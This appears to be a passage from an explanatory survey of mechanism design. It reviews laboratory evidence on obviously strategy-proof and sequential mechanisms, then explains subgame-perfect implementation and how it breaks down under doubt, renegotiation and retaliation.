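Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, describe an experiment that separates these features. They repeated Li's auctions in Berlin with the same random values and added three formats, with 66 to 72 participants in each of the five:

| Format | When bidders decide | Rivals' exits | Obviously strategy-proof |
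|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | Before the result | No clock | No |
| Passive clock | Before the clock starts | Hidden | No |
| Passive clock with exits | Before the clock starts | Shown | No |
| Live clock | While the price rises | Hidden | Yes |
| Live clock with exits | While the price rises | Shown | Yes |

With a passive clock, people submit sealed bids and then watch a price rise. Each bidder exits automatically when the price reaches their bid, and nobody can change their bid.

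The experimenters compared the average distance between bids and values after the first three auctions. Adding a passive clock to the sealed bids closed about half of the gap between Li's two formats. Letting people bid while the price rose closed another 12%, but this change was not statistically significant. Showing rivals' exits closed the rest, almost 40%.

Each share depends on the order in which one adds the features. Showing exits on the passive clock closes 25% of the gap, which leaves about 25% for live bidding instead of 12%. Live bidding therefore seems to help more when bidders can also see how many rivals are left.

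The passive clock changed only how bidders saw the result, since participants in every format saw all the bids after each auction. Even so, about 40% of sealed bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with less than 20% in every format with a clock.

Obvious dominance did better at predicting how people started. In the first auction, average errors were €6 to €10 with a live clock and €12 to €15 in the other formats. But people with a passive clock had not yet seen it when they first bid, and by their second auction they did at least as well as live-clock bidders had in their first. When the surcharge was introduced after ten auctions, live bidding gave no advantage even at the start.

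Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover dominant strategies through feedback rather than by looking for them. They also suggest that a clock leads people to consider raising their bid one step at a time. Zhang gives the second idea more weight, since a passive clock shows what each further step would do and so draws attention to how neighbouring bids compare. The experiment can't separate the effects of learning and local comparison, because the same clock provides the feedback and displays the steps.

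The effect of live exits is harder to explain, because a bidder learns nothing from a rival's exit about what the prize is worth to her, and the experimenters know of no theory that predicts the effect. In an exploratory analysis, they found that people in the live auction with exits bid closer to their values if a rival had left within €2 of their value in the previous auction.

### Better play without dominant strategies

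Seeing rivals leave can help even when it removes the dominant strategy. Suppose an auction sells several identical units at a price that rises on a clock, and a bidder wins a unit at the current price whenever her rivals' remaining demand leaves one over. A bidder who reduces her demand from two units to one is still in the auction, so rivals who see the reduction can respond in ways that change what she pays for the other unit. Honest bidding is therefore no longer a dominant strategy.

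In 2009, John Kagel and Dan Levin found that people bid honestly more often in an auction where honesty is not a dominant strategy than in its sealed-bid counterpart, where it is. Nagel and Saitto quote their conclusion that a mechanism with "a weaker solution concept" can come closer to the planner's aim if it is more transparent. Kagel and Levin also compared single-object clock auctions with and without information about when bidders dropped out, but only 13 people took part in the version without it.

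Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, found a similar pattern in matching. In groups of eight, 288 participants in Berlin played students applying to eight universities with one place each. Each group played 20 rounds, with new preferences and grades every round. Students knew everyone's preferences but only their own grades. They earned €22 for a place at their favourite university, €19 for their second choice, and so on down to €1.

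In the standard version, students submitted a ranked list and the computer ran deferred acceptance. In the iterative version, they applied to one university at a time and learned after each step whether it was holding or rejecting them. A third version also announced the lowest grade among the students each university was currently holding. The iterative versions have no dominant strategy, because a student's application can affect where others apply later, but it is still an equilibrium for every student to apply to their favourite remaining university.

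| | Ranked list | One at a time | One at a time, with cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful play, all rounds | 48% | 64% | 70% |
| Truthful play, last ten rounds | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| Stable outcomes, all rounds | 37% | 60% | 65% |

The rates of truthful play are not fully comparable. A student whose first university holds her to the end makes only one choice, so she has fewer chances to deviate from truthful play than a student who ranks eight universities. Comparing stable outcomes avoids this problem.

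The most common mistake was to skip universities that seemed likely to reject the applicant. Bó and Hakimov argue that people learn to stop doing this in the iterative versions. A student who skips her favourite for a safer choice and is rejected there sees at once that her plan has failed, whereas a student who submits a list learns only her final assignment.

This explanation doesn't require obvious dominance, which the iterative versions lack. But applying to one university is also easier than ranking eight, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the easier task from that of the feedback. Flip Klijn, Joana Pais and Marc Vorsatz (2019) found no significant difference in stability between the two formats with four students and four schools. Bó and Hakimov attribute this to the smaller market and the fact that participants knew everyone's priorities. Shorter lists leave less room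 for improvement, but neither experiment varied the size of the market.

In 2024, Bó and Hakimov extended the idea to mechanisms in which people pick an object from a menu, may lose it to someone else, and then pick again from a smaller menu. They compared this format with ranked lists and with obviously strategy-proof versions of serial dictatorship and top trading cycles, in a setting where such versions exist. Chernulich and colleagues report that behaviour was often closer to the theory's predictions with either the menus or the obviously strategy-proof versions than with lists. A mechanism therefore doesn't always have to be obviously strategy-proof to improve play.

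### The uniform rule in four versions

Nor does an obviously strategy-proof mechanism always lead to better outcomes. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, had 160 participants at Texas A&M University divide 20 units in pairs. Each person had an ideal amount, could see her partner's ideal, and received 20 points minus the distance between her share and her ideal. The experimenters applied the uniform rule in four ways:

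| Procedure | Games with the uniform rule's outcome |
|---|---|
| Both report at once | 49% |
| One reports, then the other | 54% |
| Shares move one unit at a time (obviously strategy-proof) | 44% |
| Both report at once after seeing each other's tentative reports | 74% |

In the stepwise version, both people start with 10 units and ask for 9, 10 or 11. If one asks for more and the other for less, their shares keep moving in those directions, one unit at a time, until someone stops. Moving towards one's ideal is an obviously dominant strategy. But outcomes were no better than when both people reported at once, and the difference between 44% and 49% was not significant.

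One reason is that the stepwise version requires more decisions. Suppose Ada wants 3 units and Ben wants 13, so the uniform rule gives her 7 and him 13. In the one-shot version, if Ben reports 13, Ada gets 7 for any report from 0 to 7. In the stepwise version, Ada has to ask for 9 and then let the shares move twice, while Ben has to ask for 11, let the shares move twice, and then stop at 13. If people made each of these seven decisions correctly 90% of the time, they would get all seven right less than half the time. When one person wanted 3 and the other 13, 42% of pairs reached the uniform outcome in the one-shot version and 24% did in the stepwise version.

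Brown and colleagues also found that participants made the dominant choice at a given decision point more often in the stepwise version than in any other. So the individual decisions seem to have been easier, but there were more of them, and mistakes were less likely to cancel out. In the one-shot version, many pairs reached the right outcome with reports that were not their true ideals.

The version with tentative reports let participants see both what their partner was about to report and what they themselves would get from each possible answer, so it can't show which of these helped. Only 24 people used it, and the experimenters ran the stepwise sessions in 2021, almost four years after the others. The pairs also knew each other's ideals, which made it easier to guess a partner's report than it would be with private preferences.

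### Top trading cycles and the Crawler

The experiment by Chernulich and colleagues varied the rule as well as the procedure. In Osaka, 200 participants played 20 rounds in groups of five, reallocating five objects on a line over which they had single-peaked preferences. The experimenters chose the preferences and initial owners so that top trading cycles and the Crawler give the same allocation if everyone is honest. Any difference in results must therefore come from behaviour.

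In the one-shot versions, participants ranked the five objects. In stepwise top trading cycles, each participant chose an object and, if someone else received it, chose one of the nearest objects still available. In the stepwise Crawler, each participant chose whether to keep her object or ask for a neighbouring one, and at each later step whether to stop or continue in the same direction. Only the stepwise Crawler is obviously strategy-proof.

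| | Welfare compared with honest play | Honest first choice | Honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler, stepwise | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Top trading cycles, one-shot | 86% | 69% | 66% |
| Crawler, one-shot | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Top trading cycles, stepwise | 80% | 52% | 52% |

Splitting the procedure into steps helped with the Crawler but not with top trading cycles. In both stepwise versions, people learn when the object they chose has gone to someone else, so this feedback can't explain why one came first and the other last. Nagel and Saitto's complexity measure doesn't explain it either, because it scores both stepwise versions 5 and both one-shot versions 15.

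Chernulich and colleagues suggest that the Crawler benefits from offering stop-or-continue choices that are safe whatever happens next. But the Crawler also offers at most three options at the start and two afterwards, while stepwise top trading cycles starts with a choice among all five objects. The experiment can't separate the effect of safety from that of having fewer options, which also makes an honest first choice more likely by chance. There were only two sessions for each version, and the Crawler's advantage over one-shot top trading cycles is not statistically significant when the analysis allows people in the same session to behave alike.

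### Changing only the description

A designer can also keep a one-shot mechanism and explain it to people through their menus. Every strategy-proof mechanism has such a *menu description*, and *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives a general way to write one. To check whether City Hospital is on Ada's menu, one can run the mechanism as if she had listed only City and see whether she gets it.

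This method is cumbersome because with eight hospitals, explaining one person's result requires running the mechanism eight times. The paper therefore develops more direct menu descriptions for deferred acceptance and top trading cycles.

In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025) tested a description of top trading cycles that tells participants they will get the available position they ranked highest, and that only other people's reports determine which positions are available. Chernulich and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that making contingent reasoning easier raises truthful reporting. Obvious dominance can't explain the improvement, because people still submit one report under the same rules.

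Such a description comes close to advice to be honest, so participants may follow it without understanding the mechanism. Li left all recommendations out of the instructions to avoid this problem. For a designer who only wants honest reports, it may not matter why people give them.

### Comparing the explanations

The table lists the comparisons in which the rule stayed the same and the procedure or presentation changed. It leaves out Li's auctions, which combine several of these changes.

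| Change | Makes honesty obviously dominant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship: lists to choices in turn | Yes | Better |
| Second-price auction: sealed bids to passive clock | No | Better |
| Second-price auction: passive to live clock, exits hidden | Yes | Little change |
| Deferred acceptance: lists to single applications | No | Better |
| Top trading cycles: one-shot to stepwise | No | Worse |
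| Crawler: one-shot to stepwise | Yes | Better |
| Uniform rule: one-shot to stepwise | Yes | No better |
| Uniform rule: adding tentative reports | No | Better |

Results improved in two of the four cases where the change made honesty obviously dominant, and in three of the four where it did not. But some of these tests are more informative than others. The change from a passive to a live clock comes closest to testing obviousness alone, because the rule stays the same and bidders see the same kind of clock. Its effect was small once bidders had some experience. Results under serial dictatorship and the Crawler improved much more, but those changes also made each choice smaller.

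Feedback seems to matter when people play repeatedly, but it can't fully explain why people make fewer mistakes in sequential mechanisms. In Li's single-round serial dictatorship, each person made one choice and had no earlier result to learn from, yet choosing in turn still prevented most mistakes. Feedback also didn't improve play in top trading cycles.

Information about other people improved play more consistently where experimenters tested it separately. Seeing rivals exit improved bidding, and announcing cut-offs raised truthful play in the last ten rounds of the matching experiment from 74% to 82%. Showing tentative reports in the uniform-rule experiment had the largest effect, although participants could also see their own possible payoffs. These results fit Nagel and Saitto's argument for letting people see more of one another's moves.

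Local comparison fits the passive clock and the Crawler, where people can compare what they have with the next step. It applies less well to iterative deferred acceptance, where students choose among all the universities that have not rejected them. Under the stepwise uniform rule, people also compare neighbouring amounts. They did this well, but the outcome did not improve because one early stop by either person was enough to change it. Neither local comparison nor obvious dominance accounts for this problem.

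## Sequential mechanisms that rely on subgame-perfect equilibrium

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared procedures for strategy-proof functions. A sequential mechanism can also implement functions that are not strategy-proof, which no mechanism can implement in dominant strategies. This requires the agents to know one another's types, although the designer does not know them, and to foresee how the others will act at later steps.

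Contracts are the main application. Suppose a seller makes a part for a buyer. The part is worth 14 to her if he works carefully and 10 if he does not. Both can see the value, but a court cannot. They want the price to equal the value, so that the seller earns the full return on his effort. If the contract lets the buyer name the value, she will always say 10, so this pricing rule is not strategy-proof.

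The buyer and seller could each report the value, and cancel the sale and pay fines if their reports differ. Both telling the truth is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is both reporting 10 when the value is 14. Like the second-price auction, this mechanism therefore does not achieve full implementation in Nash equilibrium.

### Challenging a report

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed how to remove the unwanted equilibria by adding steps. A mechanism of their kind works as follows:

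1. The buyer announces 10 or 14. If she says 14, she buys the part for 14.
2. If she says 10, the seller either sells it to her for 10 or challenges her.
3. If he challenges her, she pays him a fine of 5, and he offers her the part for 12. If she refuses, there is no sale. The seller then gives up the fine and pays 5 himself, so a third party receives 10.

The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

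| | Part worth 14 | Part worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| She says 14 | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| She says 10, no challenge | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| She says 10, he challenges, she accepts | −3, 17 | −7, 17 |
| She says 10, he challenges, she refuses | −5, −5 | −5, −5 |

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' strategies are best replies to one another from every point of the game onward, so we can solve the game backwards. Suppose the part is worth 14, the buyer has lied about its value, and the seller has challenged her. She pays the fine whether or not she accepts the offer. Accepting leaves her with −3 and refusing leaves her with −5, so she accepts. The seller gets 17 by challenging and 10 by not challenging, so he challenges. The buyer foresees that lying will leave her with −3, so she says 14 and gets 0.

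If the part is worth 10, a buyer who faces a challenge refuses to buy at 12, because buying would leave her with −7 instead of −5. The seller would then lose 5 by challenging, so he sells for 10. The buyer tells the truth in both cases, and nobody pays a fine.

The offer of 12 tests the buyer's announcement, because she wants the part at that price only if it is worth 14. The fine must exceed 2 to make lying unprofitable. Otherwise, a buyer who lied and then accepted the offer would do at least as well as an honest one.

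### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

The same game has a bad Nash equilibrium. When the part is worth 14, the buyer says it is worth 10 and plans to refuse any offer of 12, and the seller does not challenge her. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But the buyer's plan is an empty threat because refusing would cost her 2, so subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium.

No other mechanism can do better if all its Nash equilibria count. Suppose some mechanism has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer pays 10 when the part is worth 10. Her payoff is zero, so if she could act differently and get the part with probability q for a payment of p, then 10q − p ≤ 0. If the part is worth 14, the same alternative gives her 14q − p, which is at most 4q and so no more than the 4 she gets by buying at 10. The seller's preferences are the same in both cases, so the same actions are still an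 equilibrium when the part is worth 14, but the price of 10 is then wrong.

Eric Maskin proved in 1977 that any function that some mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium must be monotonic, meaning that a selected outcome stays selected as long as it falls in nobody's ranking. With at least three agents, monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. But the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem derives dictatorship from monotonicity, so under that theorem's conditions, a voting rule that always selects a single winner can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is dictatorial.

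Monotonicity also conflicts with charging people according to what they gain. Moore and Repullo consider a bridge worth 1 to every household in one state. In a second state, it is worth 100 to one household and still 1 to the others. If the town builds the bridge in both states, a monotonic rule cannot charge that household more in the second.

### How far subgame-perfect mechanisms reach

Moore and Repullo proved that almost every social choice function can be implemented in subgame-perfect equilibrium if there is something divisible, such as money, that everyone wants more of. With three or more agents, a mechanism with at most three stages is enough. This also holds for two agents if the mechanism can destroy enough money.

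They also found a necessary condition that applies without money. If f selects a in state θ but not in state φ, there must be a finite chain of outcomes that starts at a and ends with a pair x and y. In state θ, at each link before the last, some agent likes the outcome at least as much as the next one. At the last link, some agent likes x at least as much as y in state θ but strictly prefers y in state φ.

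In the example, the part is worth 10 in state θ and 14 in state φ, and a is a sale at 10. The next outcome in the chain, x, is the refused offer, which leaves both sides with −5, and y is the accepted offer. In θ, the seller prefers a to x and the buyer prefers x to y. In φ, the buyer prefers y to x. Nash implementation would require someone's preference between a and another outcome to reverse. With several stages, the reversal can instead be between later outcomes in the chain, as with the buyer's preference between x and y.

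In 1990, Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen strengthened this condition. At each link before the last, the current outcome must not be the relevant agent's favourite in state φ among all the outcomes the mechanism can produce, because that agent would then have no reason to move on. The seller meets this requirement because he gets 10 from the unchallenged sale and could get 17. Their condition is also sufficient with three or more agents if f has "no veto power", meaning that it selects any outcome that all agents but one like best. *Subgame perfect implementation* (Vartiainen, 2007) closed the remaining gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for three or more agents.

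The mechanisms in the general proofs are impractical. Agents announce whole states of the world simultaneously, and in some cases whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome. Moore and Repullo offer these mechanisms to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

Their mechanism for agents who can make payments is simpler. Each agent in turn announces her type, and another agent who knows her true type may challenge her. For example, if Ada says that a bridge is worth 10 to her, but Ben knows that it is worth 30, he can challenge her. She then pays a large fine and chooses between paying 20 for the bridge and going without it. If she chooses the bridge, she confirms Ben's claim, and he receives a reward. If she goes without it, he pays a fine.

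With three or more agents, any surplus from the fines can go to a third agent, so the budget always balances. For each agent, only one other person has to know her type. The town can make the efficient decision and divide the cost however it likes without outside money, which was impossible with dominant strategies.

Sequential mechanisms cannot implement every social choice function. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that if two states differ in how intensely people feel but not in how anyone ranks the outcomes, no mechanism of this kind can treat them differently. For example, no such mechanism can ensure that a fixed sum of money goes to whoever needs it most, because everyone prefers more money to less in every state.

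| Solution concept | What an agent relies on | Functions within reach, with money and three or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategies | Her own type | Strategy-proof functions |
| Nash equilibrium | Correct predictions of the others' actions, usually from knowing their types | Monotonic functions |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | The others' types, and their acting in their own interest at every later step | Almost all functions that depend only on how people rank the outcomes |

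### Bargaining after a refusal

If the buyer refuses the offer, the seller keeps a part that is useless to him but worth at least 10 to her, so they have a reason to ignore the contract and trade anyway. Suppose they would split the value equally, so that a part worth 14 would sell for 7. After a challenge, the buyer would end up with 2 by refusing and then bargaining, and with −3 by accepting, so she would refuse. The seller would also end up with 2, which is less than the 10 he gets by not challenging her, so she could lie without being challenged.

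A contract can prevent this only if the two sides cannot renegotiate it. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the problem of renegotiation is most serious with two agents, as in most contracts. The general positive results seem to hold even with renegotiation when there are at least three agents and money is available.

### Small doubts about the value

The solution also assumes that the value is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens when there is slight doubt. Its example has the same two values but a different fine and offer, and its argument also applies to the mechanism above.

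Suppose the seller misjudges the part once in 100 times and the buyer once in 10,000. If they disagree, the buyer is almost certainly right. Suppose also that she always reports her honest judgement. If the seller thinks the part is worth 14 and hears her say 10, he will conclude that he has made a mistake and won't challenge her. But then a buyer who thinks the part is worth 14 can say 10 without risk, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues proved that however rare the mistakes become, no equilibrium comes close to honest reporting by the buyer and correct challenges by the seller.

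Suppose instead that when the buyer's and seller's judgements differ, the lower one is probably right. The mechanism then has an equilibrium in which the buyer always says 10 and the seller never challenges her. If he did, she might think that he had judged the part to be worth 10 and challenged her by accident. She would then believe that it was worth 10 and refuse to pay 12. The seller expects this, so he does not challenge her. If she knew the value for certain, a challenge could not change her mind.

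Aghion and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for mechanisms with finitely many strategies. If a sequential mechanism implements a function that is not monotonic, there are arbitrarily small doubts under which it also has a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome. Sequential equilibrium adapts subgame perfection to games with hidden information by requiring each action to be optimal given beliefs that are consistent with the strategies. Nash equilibrium cannot implement non-monotonic functions, so the result applies to all the functions that adding stages had made implementable.

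Under the theorem, a bad equilibrium exists for some kinds of doubt, but people might not play it. Laboratory evidence suggests that doubts matter in practice. According to *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, buyers understated the value much more often when the information about it had 5% or 10% noise, and significantly more often even with 1%. Some sellers also challenged honest buyers because they thought the buyers might accept the offer anyway.

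### Retaliation

Mechanisms of this kind can fail even when both sides know the value exactly. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016) found that a substantial number of participants lied in that case.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, investigated why. In their experiment, a seller first chose how much costly effort to put into a good, and both sides saw the resulting value. The buyer then announced a value, which determined the price, and the seller could challenge the announcement. If the seller did, the buyer paid a fine and was offered the good at a new price, which she should accept only if she had lied. For example, a buyer who announced 100 when the value was 200 would be offered the good at 105. If she refused, there was no trade and the seller also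 paid a fine.

Buyers typically understated the value slightly, and sellers seldom challenged these small lies. When they did, the buyers usually refused the offer, although accepting it would have earned them more money. Buyers refused about 80% of all offers that followed a challenge. Buyers correctly expected to get away with small lies, and sellers correctly expected refusals. The participants thus behaved much as in the bad Nash equilibrium, because the buyers' threat to refuse was credible.

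Fehr and colleagues attribute this pattern to retaliation by buyers who have just paid a large fine and want to hurt the seller, even at a cost to themselves. Two weeks before the experiment, participants had filled in a questionnaire about their tendency to retaliate, and buyers who scored high were significantly more willing to tell small lies. Random mistakes cannot explain the pattern, because careless buyers would also have accepted offers that they should have refused.

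In the example with values of 10 and 14, the buyer can retaliate cheaply. If she refuses the offer of 12, she loses 2 and the seller loses 22, since he ends up with −5 instead of 17. She will therefore refuse if she is willing to give up about 9 cents to make him lose a dollar. Retaliation is more expensive for the seller. If he expects a refusal, challenging a buyer who lied costs him 15 and her 9, so he would have to be willing to give up $1.67 to make her lose a dollar.

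Larger fines make the problem worse. If both fines rose from 5 to 20, retaliating would cost the buyer only 4 cents for each dollar the seller lost. *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) proves that for every mechanism of this form in which the price varies with the value, there is some distribution of vengefulness, the same for buyers and sellers, under which some buyers lie.

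The 2014 paper also reports two attempts to repair the mechanism:

- **Lower fines.** Buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies, and some told larger lies instead. If a buyer expects a challenge even when she is honest, she does better to report the lowest possible value, pay the fine and accept a cheap offer. Only 34.5% of announcements were truthful.
- **A lower initial price.** This gave buyers more reason to be honest. They told fewer small lies, and sellers challenged such lies more often, but many buyers still refused the offers. Some overstated the value because they feared that a seller would challenge the truth.

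When buyers and sellers could opt out, only 36% of pairs kept the mechanism with lower fines, and 35% kept the one with the lower price. A majority also opted out of the original mechanism.

### Mechanisms that use people's motives

Fehr and colleagues later designed a "retaliatory-seller" mechanism that makes use of retaliation. It makes the seller feel wronged exactly when he ought to challenge the buyer, so his anger gives him another reason to do so. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with a mechanism designed around such motives. Such a mechanism requires the designer to know something about how people react to unkindness as well as what they want to buy.

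*Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Holden, Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) instead assumes that an agent prefers to tell the truth when lying would gain her nothing. In the example, the buyer and the seller could then report the value simultaneously. The buyer pays the value she reports, plus a fine of 5 to a third party if the seller's report differs from hers.

The seller's report does not affect what he receives, so even a slight preference for honesty makes truth-telling his strictly dominant strategy. The buyer then does best by telling the truth too. If the part is worth 14, she gets 0 by saying 14 and −1 by saying 10. If it is worth 10, she gets 0 by saying 10 and −9 by saying 14.

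This mechanism needs only one round of reports and two steps of reasoning. The buyer has to know that the seller will not play a dominated strategy, but neither side has to work out what would happen after a challenge and a refusal. The result also holds if there is a small chance of misjudging the value, because lying would still cost the buyer almost 1.

Holden and colleagues proved that the method can implement any social choice function with two or more agents if the designer can punish one agent without affecting another who has a preference for honesty. It works even when no agent's ranking of the outcomes changes between states, a case where subgame-perfect equilibrium alone does not work.

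The experiments with noisy information offer some support for their assumption, because they suggest that much of the truth-telling when both sides knew the value came from a dislike of lying and not from the mechanism's incentives. But the seller would like the buyer to believe that he always reports 14, because she would then pay 14 even for a part worth 10 to avoid the fine. In a single encounter she has no reason to believe this, since he gains nothing by lying once she has reported. A seller who deals with many buyers, however, might lie to build a reputation for always reporting 14.

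### When only the agent knows her type

All these mechanisms use one agent's knowledge to check another's report. If the seller could not judge the part's value, he would have no basis for a challenge, and the buyer would always report 10.

Baliga (1999), in *Implementation in Economic Environments with Incomplete Information*, studied sequential mechanisms for three or more agents who know only their own types. The types are independent, and there is enough money for large rewards and fines. A sequential mechanism can implement a social choice function only if truthful reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the function's direct mechanism. If this condition holds, and for any two states some agent ranks some pair of outcomes differently, a mechanism with several stages can implement the function without unwanted equilibria.

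Sequential steps can therefore remove bad equilibria when types are private, but agents still need an incentive to tell the truth. A designer who wants to implement the wider range of outcomes that subgame-perfect mechanisms allow has to rely on what agents know about one another and on their ability to predict how others will respond to a challenge. A dominant-strategy mechanism requires neither, but it cannot make the buyer pay the buyer's full value for the part.
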